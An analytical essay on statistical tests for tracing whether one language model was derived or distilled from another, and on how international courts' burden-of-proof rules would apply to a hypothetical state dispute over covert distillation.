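A model can have several ancestors, for example if someone merged two models or fine-tuned a model that was itself fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a procedure that produces a list of likely ancestors instead of a single name. The procedure queries the suspect and a pool of candidates, then tests the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. If one is significantly closer, the procedure moves it to the list and tests the rest again, stopping when it can no longer tell the remaining candidates apart. With enough prompts, the list should contain every true ancestor in the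 pool at least 95 per cent of the time. On a benchmark built from 455 models, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

This guarantee limits how often the list misses a true ancestor, but not how often it includes a model that is not an ancestor, so it could easily be misused in court. If a suspect has no ancestor in the pool but shares a lot of training data with one candidate, the candidates are not equally close to it, and the procedure would correctly reject its null hypothesis and put that candidate on the list. Qiu and colleagues prove that the list will eventually contain only true ancestors, but only by assuming that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model is, which an accused developer would dispute. The method is more useful for deciding which models an investigator should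 examine more closely.

### Tests for distillation after the fact

When the student model has learned from the teacher only through its answers, the test has to detect the teacher's influence on the student's behavior. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that examining the student alone was unreliable, because some teachers produce text that any model can easily predict. They got much better results by also using an earlier checkpoint, a version of the student or its predecessor saved before the suspected distillation.

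The tester gives the same prompts to several possible teachers and measures how much better the suspect model predicts each teacher's answers than its earlier checkpoint does. Suppose the improvement, measured per token on a logarithmic scale, is 0.30 for DeepSeek-R1's answers and 0.10 for those of the next-best candidate. R1 is then the most likely teacher, with a margin of 0.20. To decide whether distillation took place at all, the tester checks whether the margin is significantly above a threshold set using models whose history is known. The tester repeats this with a second set of prompts and accepts the result only if both sets identify the same teacher.

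Picking the right teacher from a list was much easier than deciding whether any of the models listed was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students themselves and identified the teacher every time. They also identified R1 as the teacher of seven published models known to have trained on its answers. But this task assumes that one of the candidates was the teacher, which a court would have to decide. When the method also had to decide whether distillation had happened, it detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students. These included all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, a Meta model that answers without long reasoning.

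To measure false alarms, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the method would identify another model as the teacher. It never did so when the models used to set the threshold included other students of the missing teacher. When they did not, the method identified a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. An American developer could reduce this risk by distilling its own model into test students and using these to set the threshold.

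Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem for closed models. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, identification accuracy fell to zero. Many commercial models show customers only an answer or a summary of the reasoning. The poor result for Llama's students suggests that a student trained on such text may carry a signal too faint to detect.

The same researchers applied the method to some disputed models. Their results suggest that Alibaba's QwQ-32B may have trained on R1's answers, and that R1 may itself have learned from OpenAI's o1 or from an earlier preview of QwQ. They call these findings preliminary and not enough for definite conclusions. They had no suitable earlier checkpoint for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS and used the much older GPT-2 XL instead, so that result is hardly usable. DeepSeek would also point out that one of the researchers works at OpenAI,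 which helped fund the work.

A second test in the same paper shows that a very low p-value does not by itself prove distillation. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use characters outside the basic English set unusually often, so Rawat and colleagues checked whether suspected models had become better at predicting those characters. Four student models trained on o1's answers had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 on their scale. But a Google Gemma 3 model that they did not expect to have been distilled from o1 also had a gap, of 0.037, with a p-value of 5 in 100 billion. That gap was real, but distillation from o1 probably did not cause it. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.94, more than ten times that of the known students. Heavy use of o1's answers could explain this, but the gap is so far outside the range tested on known cases that it could also have another cause.

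An outside tester may not have a checkpoint from before the distillation, or may unknowingly choose one from after it. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoint method on twelve published models that various groups had made by further training models distilled from R1. On maths prompts, the method traced all twelve to R1 when given the model from before the distillation, but only three when given the already distilled parent.

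Their own method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the model solves the equation" becomes article, noun, verb, article, noun, and counts sequences of three to five labels. The counts form a profile of the sentence patterns each candidate teacher uses most. SCOUT discards patterns that all the candidates use about equally often, then measures how close the suspect model's answers are to each profile. Because some models write in a generic style that is close to every other model's, SCOUT also corrects for how close the candidates are to one another. If no candidate is clearly closest, SCOUT gives no answer.

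SCOUT traced all twelve models to R1, on both maths and conversation prompts, and correctly classified the two base models from before the distillation as not R1's students. In separate experiments with newly trained students, it detected 18 of 19 trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. It produced no false positives when Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher. In the same experiments, the checkpoint method produced 3 false positives in 19 for maths and 5 in 19 for conversation, rising to 10 and 12 when the teacher was not used to set the threshold. The checkpoint method therefore performed considerably worse than Rawat's team had reported. Since Jang's team was promoting a competing method, someone with no stake in either should repeat the comparison.

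Jang and colleagues warn against treating such results as conclusive. SCOUT became much less accurate when the list contained several closely related models, so it may identify the right family but the wrong model. They also found that enough further fine-tuning could make the earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tested. A developer that knows about these tests could therefore remove the traces through fine-tuning, so a clean result does not establish that it never used the teacher.

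Chen and Du's method of counting comparison models takes more work but produces a p-value for one teacher and one suspect. The tester trains two groups of "shadow" models from the same starting model on the same questions. One group is trained on the teacher's written reasoning, and the other only on reference answers. The tester then measures how well each shadow predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question, and checks which group's results the suspect's more closely resemble.

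Chen and Du tested whether suspect models had been distilled from a Qwen teacher, using students based on Llama and 50 shadow models for comparison in each group. Single questions could barely distinguish distilled models from independent ones, but the combined evidence from 500 questions separated the two groups completely. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one, at a false positive rate (the share of unrelated models a test flags) of about 2 per cent. Fifty comparison models cannot establish a rate below about 1 in 50. Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning scored closer to the independent group, but the test still flagged them.

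The method's conditions would be difficult to meet in a real dispute. It assumes that the tester trained the shadows with the same procedure the suspect's developer used, but an accused developer keeps its procedure private. The test questions must also come from the suspect's training data. Chen and Du propose taking them from provider logs, but logs cannot establish that the answers were used in training, which is the point in dispute. In addition, the innocent shadows were trained on plain reference answers, whereas a modern developer may have trained on reasoning generated by its own larger model or a third company's. Such a suspect might resemble the teacher more than any innocent shadow does. A fair test would need a third group of shadows trained on reasoning from models other than the teacher.

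### Marks placed in advance

A provider that expects copying can mark its answers before anyone collects them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older kind of watermark. For each new token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the provider's model slightly favours green tokens. The text looks ordinary to a reader without the key, but a student model trained on enough of it learns the same preference.

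The older watermark favours all green tokens equally. The newer method uses a small stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which green tokens a student would learn most from, and favours those. The tester later gives the suspect n different contexts and measures g, the average probability that it continues with a green token. An unrelated model should average one half. The p-value is at most

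exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51 per cent gives a p-value of about 0.14, which proves little. A share of 52 per cent gives about 0.0003.

A watermark test has a simpler null hypothesis than other distillation tests, because a model that was never trained on the marked text can match the secret key only by chance. A similar style cannot produce the match, and shared training data can do so only if it contains marked answers. The tester does not need the suspect's weights, although the test takes less work with them. But the accuser must show that it chose the key before it tested the suspect. Otherwise it could have tried thousands of keys and presented the one that happened to fit.

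The mark also makes the provider's model worse. In a test with school maths problems, Xu and colleagues' method gave a p-value of about 0.01, against 0.09 for the older watermark at the same teacher accuracy. With strong marks, the teacher solved 52 per cent of the problems under the new method and 47 per cent under the old one. Few providers would accept a serious loss of quality for all their customers, so the researchers expect them to mark only traffic they already suspect. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the evidence weakens as the marked share falls. The method also cannot show that a student trained on answers collected before the provider began marking them.

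### What a positive result is worth

A court needs two numbers to turn a test result into the probability that an accusation is true. The first is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For a positive result, this is the test's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. The second is the prior, the probability the court would give the accusation before hearing about the test. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds that the accusation is true.

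In the evaluation of 176 models, the black-box test detected 146 of 160 derivatives, or 91.25 per cent, and its false positive rate was 1 in 2,400. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is therefore 0.9125 × 2,400 = 2,190. If the prior probability of derivation is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99, a positive result raises the odds to 2,190 to 99, or about 22 to 1. The probability of derivation is then about 96 per cent.

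Suppose there are 10,000 suspect models, of which 100 are derivatives. The test would catch about 91 of these and wrongly flag about 4 of the 9,900 others, so about 91 of the 95 flagged models would actually be derivatives.

But a rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain. If the 2,400 pairs were independent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.23 per cent, more than five times the observed rate. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 393, and the probability would fall to about 80 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the pairs reuse the same 160 descendants and 16 base models and so are not independent. If two families happened to resemble each other, many pairs could produce false alarms together.

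Chen and Du's distillation test caught every guilty suspect at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. With the same prior of 1 in 100, the result is only about 34 per cent. Among 10,000 suspects, the test would catch all 100 guilty ones but also flag 198 innocent ones. The prior makes an enormous difference:

| Probability before the test | Black-box test, observed rates (ratio 2,190) | Black-box test, upper bound on false positives (ratio 393) | Distillation test (ratio 50) |
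|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 28% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 80% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.6% | 98% | 85% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.95% | 99.7% | 98% |

A distillation test that would be weak evidence against a randomly chosen model can therefore be strong evidence against a company whose employees' accounts already appear in provider logs. But if the accuser first suspected a model because it wrote like Claude, the court must not use that resemblance both to raise the prior probability of distillation and as the test result. How high the final probability must be is a legal question, and courts have answered it differently.

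A test with no recorded false positives can also mislead when the sample is small. SCOUT had none in 19 maths trials, but the same kind of confidence interval allows a false positive rate of up to about 18 per cent. At that rate, and with SCOUT's detection rate of 18 in 19, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5, which would raise a prior probability of 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. SCOUT's true false positive rate may be far lower, but 19 trials are too few to show it.

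For the training-order test, the p-values are so small that human error becomes the main concern. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone mixed up two models, or that the accuser's record of its training order is false in a way that produces a match, the likelihood ratio could not be much above 1,000, even with a p-value of 1 in 100 million. This is because either error could produce a positive result against an innocent developer. The accuser would gain more from having a second laboratory repeat the work than from running more queries.

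A negative result from the black-box test would reduce an even chance of derivation to about 8 per cent, because the test missed 14 of 160 derivatives (8.75 per cent) and cleared nearly all the unrelated pairs. That helps an accused developer, but the miss rate was measured on models whose makers were not trying to hide their origins.

### Innocent explanations for a match

Even a correct match may not mean that the accused developer collected the teacher's answers, since the developer may have found them on the web or in a public dataset. A fingerprint likewise shows that marked text reached the training data, but not who obtained it from the provider. Marking only the answers sent to a suspected group of accounts would narrow the source to those accounts, though their holders could still have sold or published what they received.

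A small amount of text can be enough to identify a student model's teacher. In an experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the teacher became identifiable after the student had trained on just 32 examples. The student was learning only from those examples at that stage, so a few dozen stray answers among trillions of tokens would probably not leave such a trace. But a small public dataset used in the last stage of training could leave one. The accused could respond by producing the dataset and showing when and where it was downloaded.

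The teacher's influence may also have passed through another model. If R1 learned from o1, and a third developer trained on R1's answers with DeepSeek's permission, that developer's model might show traces of o1. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their method would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them before training.

Shared training data is a serious problem for any test based on similar outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. The training-order test avoids this problem, and so does a secret fingerprint as long as the shared data contains no marked text. The black-box test raised only one false alarm even though unrelated developers use much of the same web text, which is somewhat reassuring. It would be less reassuring in a dispute between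 two companies that had bought the same specialised dataset.

Two models can also resemble each other because both descend from a third. Many developers start from an open model such as Llama or Qwen, as its licence may allow. If the accuser and the accused started from the same one, their models would share much of their behaviour and weights even though neither had copied the other. A court cannot use the evaluation of 176 models to estimate how often this would cause a false accusation, because the unrelated pairs in it came from different families. The likelihood ratio of 2,190 applies to whether a model belongs to a family, and would be badly wrong if used to decide whether the accused's model descends from the accuser's or both descend from a third.

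A match could also mean that the accuser's model was derived from the suspect's, since most similarity scores are the same in both directions. Release dates often show which model came first, as when one was published months before the other, but a company that never released its model would need dated training records.

Li and colleagues developed a way to infer which of two models was derived from the other, using their weights and those of a third model from the same family. Fine-tuning moves a model's billions of weights in some direction, and two separate fine-tuning runs almost always move them in nearly perpendicular directions. The paths from a parent to two of its children are therefore about 90 degrees apart. The paths from one child to the parent and to the other child are separated by a smaller angle, because both lead back towards the parent. That angle is 45 degrees if the two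 runs moved the weights equally far. The model with the wider angle is probably the parent.

With one additional family member, this rule identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of decisions. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with accuracy averaging 82.4 per cent across the two kinds of pair. An investigator would need all three sets of weights. Li and colleagues did not test the method on weights that someone had altered to defeat it.

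Testing many suspects produces false matches by chance alone. At a rate of one false match per 2,400 pairs, a government that compared 50 of its companies' models with 1,000 foreign ones would make 50,000 comparisons and should expect about 21 false matches even if nobody had copied anything. A court that heard about only one of them would be badly misled. The accuser should therefore disclose every comparison it made, or name the suspect on other evidence before testing it.

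The usual correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50,000 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes one in a million. The training-order test can reach that with enough queries. Chen and Du's method would need about a million innocent shadow models for each suspect. A tester can also rerun a flagged pair with new prompts, which would expose a match that arose from an unlucky choice of prompts, but not one that arose from shared data or a common ancestor, because that resemblance would remain.

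## Who has to prove what

Provider logs and lineage tests will often leave a court unsure whether a developer trained on another model's answers. The burden of proof decides which side loses when the court is unsure, and it matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose a court treats a fact as established once it is 75 per cent sure, and it puts the chance that the accused trained on the answers at 40 per cent. If the accuser has to prove the training, the accused wins. If the accused has to prove that it did not train on the answers, it loses on the same evidence, because the court is only 60 per cent sure of that. Under this standard, the burden decides every case where the court's estimate falls between 25 and 75 per cent. Under the "more probable than not" standard, the burden matters only when the two accounts are equally likely.

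### The general rule

A party before the International Court of Justice has to prove the facts it asserts. The Court applied this rule in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), after Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising a pulp mill on the river between them. A 1975 treaty obliged both countries to consult each other about such projects and to protect the water. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, under which states guard against serious harm before the science is certain, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill harmless. It also argued that the treaty placed an equal burden on both sides, so that Argentina had to show harm and Uruguay had to show there was none. The first argument had some support among scholars. Ambrus, in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (2012), counts a "shift" in the burden among the interpretations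 of the precautionary principle.

The Court rejected both arguments. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but did not accept that the approach reversed the burden of proof. It also found nothing in the treaty that divided the burden equally. Uruguay had argued that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden. The Court did not adopt that position, but states that want a different rule should still write it into their treaties.

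Under this ruling, Argentina lost its claim that the eucalyptus plantations supplying the mill were harming the river, because it offered no evidence. Tomka and Proulx recount that the International Court of Justice also found too little evidence to blame the mill for an alleged rise in phenolic substances in the water. The Court held that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult Argentina, but not its duties to protect the environment.

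An accusing state could adapt Argentina's argument from *Pulp Mills* and say that, because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards, the developer of a suspected copy should have to prove where it came from. The International Court of Justice rejected Argentina's argument, so this one is unlikely to succeed unless the relevant treaty reverses the burden.

The general rule applies to the respondent's assertions as well. If China said only that Alibaba had not trained a Qwen model on Claude's answers, it would be denying the American claim and would have nothing to prove. If it said that the answers came from a public dataset, it would be asserting a fact and would need to produce the dataset and some record of when Alibaba downloaded it. A well-advised respondent might therefore say as little as possible. The Court tried to discourage this in *Pulp Mills* by adding that the respondent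 should co-operate by providing any evidence it has that could help resolve the dispute. But it did not make failure to co-operate a reason to reverse the burden.

The judgment also affects how an accuser should present a lineage test. Some of the scientists in *Pulp Mills* spoke as members of their governments' legal teams. The Court said it would have preferred them to testify as experts, so that the other side and the judges could question them. It declined to rank the experts by independence and said it would weigh the evidence itself. An American statistician who tested Qwen should therefore expect questions about the choice of comparison models, the number of models tested and the source of funding.

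The rule has older roots in the presumption that states act lawfully. Cheng's *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals*, a standard work from 1953, quotes an arbitrator's ruling that a state's international responsibility "is not to be presumed". Cheng concludes that the party alleging a violation has to prove it. He also reports that tribunals more widely presume whatever is normal or more probable. Under that principle, the fact that distillation is common in the industry would be weak evidence that a particular company secretly used Claude, because much distillation is legitimate.

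### When the disputed fact is a negative

Proving that something did not happen is often harder than proving that it did. The International Court of Justice relaxed the general rule for this reason in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), which Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of a Guinean businessman. Guinea alleged, among other things, that the authorities had not told Diallo why they were arresting him. The Court held that an applicant cannot generally be expected to prove this kind of negative, because a public authority that followed the correct procedure can usually produce documents to show it.

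The Court limited the exception in two ways. Missing documents do not always mean that the authority failed in its duty, since not every duty normally produces paperwork. The time that has passed also matters, presumably because files get lost. The Court concluded that neither party alone bore the burden of proof on facts like these.

Two documents recorded that Diallo entered detention on 5 November 1995 and left it on 10 January 1996. The Congo claimed to have released him after two days and rearrested him in January, but it had no record of either event, and the Court found that he had been detained for all 66 days. The Congo also said that officials had told Diallo orally of his right to contact his consulate. It first said this after a judge asked about it in April 2010, and the Court did not accept the claim because nothing supported it.

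Guinea still had to support its other allegations. It said that the authorities had rearrested Diallo on 14 January, having given the date as 17 January in its written pleadings, but it had no evidence for either date. The Court accepted only the detention from 25 January, which the Congo admitted. It also rejected, for lack of evidence, the allegation that guards had threatened Diallo with death.

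The Court's concern in *Diallo* about requiring a party to prove a negative favours the accused in a distillation case. Guinea asserted a negative, that officials had omitted a step the law required. The accuser in a distillation case asserts something positive, that the developer put certain answers into its training data. If the burden moved, the accused would have to prove that it never trained on those answers.

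The Court's other reason, that the authority had the documents, favours the accuser more. A large developer normally has some record of what it trained on, so it can support a denial that it used Claude's outputs with a list of what it did use. The list shows only what the developer chose to include, but an outside expert could test it by rerunning a stretch of the training from a saved checkpoint with the listed data and checking whether the resulting weights are similar. Exact reproduction is difficult on large computer systems, however, and a check on one stretch would not rule out the use of Claude's outputs in another.

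In *Diallo*, the Congo was also answering for its own officials and files. A private developer is not a public authority, and its government may not have copies of its training records. No treaty in force requires the developer or its government to keep such records, so a gap in them is much weaker evidence than the missing arrest papers were in *Diallo*.

The exception fits much better when the claim is that a state failed to investigate. If a treaty obliged governments to investigate complaints of covert derivation, the United States could allege that China had received a complaint and done nothing. An investigation normally produces a file, so a tribunal could reasonably expect China to show when it opened the case, what it asked the company and what the company replied. But China's failure to investigate would not prove that the company had trained on another model's answers.

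### The WTO's two steps

WTO panels use a more explicit method for deciding when the respondent has to answer. The WTO's Appellate Body set it out in *United States – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), a dispute about an American limit on imports of these garments from India. A textile agreement allowed temporary limits if a surge in imports was seriously damaging a domestic industry. India argued that the United States had to prove it met these conditions because it had imposed the limit.

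The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must present enough evidence to raise a presumption that it is true. The other side then loses unless it rebuts the presumption. India therefore had to make the first showing that the American measure broke the agreement. It did so, the United States failed to rebut it, and India won, as it had before the panel. In a later case the Appellate Body explained that a panel must rule for the complaining party if nobody effectively refutes its prima facie case.

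In most cases only the burden of producing evidence moves, although the Appellate Body wrote that the burden "shifts". In 1999, a WTO panel in a case about American trade sanctions said it would give the respondent the benefit of the doubt if the evidence was evenly balanced. The respondent therefore needs only to cast enough doubt on the claim, not to prove the opposite.

The method's main weakness is that nobody can say in advance how much evidence is needed to raise the presumption. The Appellate Body said this would vary from measure to measure and case to case. That uncertainty is manageable in trade disputes, where the challenged measure is usually a published law or an official decision. In a dispute about secret training, the parties could spend most of the case arguing over whether there was enough evidence to require the accused to respond.

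Kinsch notes that German courts can treat unrebutted prima facie evidence as full proof, but only for standardised events, in which one fact typically accompanies another. A rear-end collision, for example, usually means that the driver behind was at fault. It is doubtful that bulk collection of a model's answers typically accompanies training in the same way. Nobody has published figures on how many customers who collect answers in bulk train on them and how many use them to test their own products.

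### Patented processes and identical products

Article 34 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, can place the burden of proof on the accused. It addresses a long-standing problem for patent owners. Suppose a chemical company patents a new way of making a dye, and a competitor starts selling the same dye. Anyone can buy the dye and analyse it, but only the competitor knows how its factory makes it.

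Under Article 34, courts must have the power to order the competitor to prove that it used a different process. In at least one of two situations, each WTO member must also require its courts to presume that a competitor who made an identical product without the patent owner's consent used the patented process, unless the competitor proves otherwise. In the first situation, the product made by the patented process is new. In the second, there is a substantial likelihood that the competitor used the patented process, and the patent owner could not find out despite reasonable efforts. The court must also take account of the competitor's legitimate interest in protecting its manufacturing and business secrets.

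Patent law in both the United States and China can presume that a product was made by a patented process unless its maker proves otherwise. American law requires the patent holder to show a substantial likelihood that the process was used and a reasonable effort to find out. China's patent law applies the presumption to new products, and rules its Supreme People's Court issued in 2020 let courts demand proof from the maker of an older product under conditions close to the American ones. Neither government could easily argue, then, that making a company explain a hidden process is unfair in principle.

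But Article 34 covers the powers WTO members must give their own courts in civil patent cases, not a dispute between the two states. As with the TRIPS duty to protect secret information, a WTO panel would examine only whether Chinese law gave its courts those powers.

Even in a national court, the article would rarely apply to distillation. It protects a patented process, whereas Anthropic complains that others used its model's answers, not that they copied a patented training method. The article also requires an identical product, and a student model has different weights from its teacher and usually answers many questions differently. An exact copy of stolen weights would be identical, but comparing the weights would then give the accuser such strong evidence that it would hardly need a presumption.

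The conditions for the presumption are still a useful model for a new rule. They combine evidence that makes the accusation likely, a genuine attempt by the accuser to establish the facts itself, and protection for the accused's secrets.

### What each side would file

Suppose a treaty prohibited covert training on foreign models' outputs and made each state answerable for its companies. Suppose also that the United States brought a claim that Alibaba had trained a particular Qwen model on the Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The table shows how the four rules would apply to proving that the exchanges were used in training. Article 34 would not apply to this claim, so the last row borrows only its conditions.

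| Rule | What the United States files | What China files | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule (*Pulp Mills*) | Logs, evidence that Alibaba controlled the accounts, and a lineage test on the Qwen model | A denial may be enough; any explanation needs its own evidence | United States |
| Negative facts (*Diallo*) | The same evidence, because training is a positive fact | The same; also official files if the treaty requires an investigation | United States |
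| Prima facie case (WTO) | Enough evidence to raise a presumption of training | Evidence that casts real doubt on it | United States |
| Presumption modelled on Article 34 | Evidence that training is substantially likely, and a record of its attempts to find out | Proof that the training did not include the answers | China |

The WTO method and the general rule give the same result when the evidence is evenly balanced. But a WTO panel must rule for the accuser if a prima facie case goes unanswered, whereas the ICJ has not bound itself to such a sequence and weighs all the evidence together.

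The United States would have to file the prompts as well as the total of 151 million exchanges, because the total alone should not raise a presumption of training. If the prompts and account records raised the court's estimate of the probability of training to 10 per cent, a positive result from Chen and Du's distillation test would raise it to about 85 per cent. That could reasonably count as a prima facie case, provided the tester had chosen suitable comparison models.

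China could answer in several ways, such as having Alibaba search the model's training data for the logged answers under a neutral expert's supervision. To protect both companies' secrets, Anthropic could convert each answer into a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text, and the expert could look for the same codes in Alibaba's data. A match would be very damaging. Finding no matches would be less persuasive, because changing a single word changes the code, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers showed how easily a developer can translate answers before training on them. The expert would therefore also need to look for close paraphrases and translations, which means reading at least some of the text.

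Alibaba might instead admit that its staff had used Claude but say they used it to write software or evaluate its own models. It could support this with the code they produced or with dated evaluation results that matched the requests in the logs. Under the WTO method, this could be enough to rebut the presumption even if some requests remained unexplained. It would not be enough under a presumption modelled on Article 34, because Alibaba could have used the same answers for both evaluation and training. China would need a full account of the model's training data, supported by people who had worked on it and could answer questions.

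### Should the burden move?

The case for moving the burden of proof to the accused developer is that only the developer knows what happened, and it can search its training data in a way that no outsider can. If the accused never has to respond, a careful distiller can win by hiding its accounts, paraphrasing the outputs it copied and staying silent. A duty to respond would also give developers a reason to keep good records.

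Human rights courts have accepted a similar argument. The World Organisation Against Torture's handbook *Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* covers a state's obligation to account for injuries suffered in custody. The European Court of Human Rights can hold a government responsible if someone entered custody in good health, came out injured and the government has no convincing explanation. The injury is strong evidence that something happened while the state was in control, whereas a lineage match is more ambiguous because it can have innocent causes. A detainee is also far more vulnerable than Anthropic or the United States government.

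The main argument against moving the burden is that a state could then accuse a rival's leading developer with little evidence, and the developer would have to choose between losing the case and revealing how it builds its models. China could use the same rule against OpenAI or Anthropic. An honest developer might also lack adequate records, perhaps because it bought data from a contractor that has since closed, deleted web pages for legal reasons, or started as a small team that did not document its early work.

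The risk to innocent developers depends heavily on what the accuser has to show first. Suppose states accuse 100 developers, 80 of whom are innocent, and 30 per cent of the innocent ones cannot document their training. If an accusation alone shifted the burden of proof to the developer, 24 innocent developers would lose. If the accuser first needed a positive result from a test with a 2 per cent false positive rate, the burden would shift to only one or two of the 80, and on average fewer than one would lose for lack of records. The real number would probably be higher, because states would tend to accuse developers whose models already resembled their own. Even so, requiring strong initial evidence would prevent most of these wrongful losses.

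Shifting only the burden of producing evidence to the developer would further reduce the risk that an innocent developer loses because its records are incomplete. The developer could answer with whatever it had, such as saved checkpoints, staff testimony or an independent test, and would win if this left the evidence evenly balanced. This is a better rule than a complete reversal, at least until a treaty obliges developers to keep training records. A guilty developer could still destroy its records and blame poor record-keeping, so the court would have to ask when the records disappeared and whether the developer already knew of the complaint.

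The ICJ is unlikely to reverse the burden merely because the accused controls the evidence. It held in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case that a state's exclusive control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof.

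## Inference when the accused controls the evidence: the Corfu Channel case

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice left the burden of proof on Britain but made it easier to meet. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about a minefield, but the Court inferred that knowledge from circumstantial evidence and held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines. A state that alleges covert model derivation would need a similar inference.

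### The minefield and the British claims

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north from the Greek island of Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The British navy had cleared the channel of mines in 1944 and checked it again early in 1945. Near the Albanian port of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing it. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. An Albanian battery had fired towards two British cruisers in the strait that May, and Britain had sent the four warships partly to see whether Albania would fire again.

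Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines of the German GY type in the same channel. Albania suggested that someone had laid them after the explosions. But the damage to the ships fitted moored mines of this kind and ruled out floating or magnetic ones. If the minefield was laid later, the ships must have hit two other such mines that earlier sweeps had missed, close together and on the same afternoon. The Court considered this too improbable to accept. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949), Azevedo disagreed with other parts of the judgment but accepted this finding, describing it as a process of elimination that left a single cause.

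Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines, had colluded with Yugoslavia to have Yugoslav ships lay them, or had at least known about them. Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid them itself, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

The allegation of collusion rested mainly on the testimony of Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer. He said that around 18 October he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at Šibenik, and that the ships had left and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Šibenik to check his account. They found that he could have seen the loading from a passing launch, but that the terrain would have hidden the moored ships from the terrace where he said he had watched them that evening.

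Kovacic's testimony that ships had loaded mines at Šibenik did not prove that the same ships had laid them off Saranda, so the Court did not decide whether he was honest. He knew about the laying only from a Yugoslav officer, and Krylov (1949) noted in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov* that this officer had heard it from someone else. The Court also found no proof that Yugoslavia had any GY mines, and gave little weight to Yugoslavia's alliance with Albania. It held that so grave a charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and later described this standard as "fully conclusive" evidence. Similarly, a provider's logs can show that someone collected a model's answers without proving that they trained another model on them.

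The experts suggested tracing the mines by the number stamped on each one's bottom plate. German record cards might have shown where each mine came from, but the experts did not have the cards. A watermark likewise depends on a trustworthy record of its key.

### How the Court inferred that Albania knew

The mines lay in Albanian waters, but the International Court of Justice held that this alone did not prove Albania knew about them. A state in that position may have to explain what happened and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because its exclusive control over the area often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed the injured state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". This widened the range of evidence Britain could rely on but did not lower the standard of proof, since the inferences still had to "leave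 no room for reasonable doubt".

*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, argued that in practice the Court had shifted the burden of proof. That goes a little too far. Albania was under pressure to answer with evidence, but it would still have won if most of the judges had been left with a reasonable doubt.

The Court began with Albania's watch over the strait. Since May, Albania had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its forces had fired towards the British cruisers. A week after the explosions, someone also fired at a tug and barges belonging to a United Nations relief agency, which the Court treated as further evidence of this vigilance. Both sides agreed that the minefield was recent, so whoever laid it did so while Albania was watching the strait closely. The Court concluded that Albania was unlikely to have been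 unaware of it.

Albania's later conduct also suggested that it had known about the minelaying. In two telegrams to the UN Secretary-General in November, it protested against the British minesweeping but not against the minelaying, which would have been a serious violation of its sovereignty if it had not consented. It did not warn shipping or open an investigation, whereas Greece immediately set up a commission of inquiry. The Court thought this behaviour made sense if Albania had known and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

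The Court also had to decide whether lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelayers. Its three appointed experts, naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, estimated that the ships had spent at least two hours in the area and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The Court found their first report inconclusive, so it sent the Swedish and Dutch officers to Saranda.

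On the moonless night of 28 January 1949, one expert and the two sides' own experts kept watch from St George's Monastery, which overlooks the strait. The other expert sailed past in a small motor vessel without lights. The group at the monastery heard the engine at 1,800 metres, first saw the vessel at 670 metres and kept it in sight until it was about 1,900 metres away.

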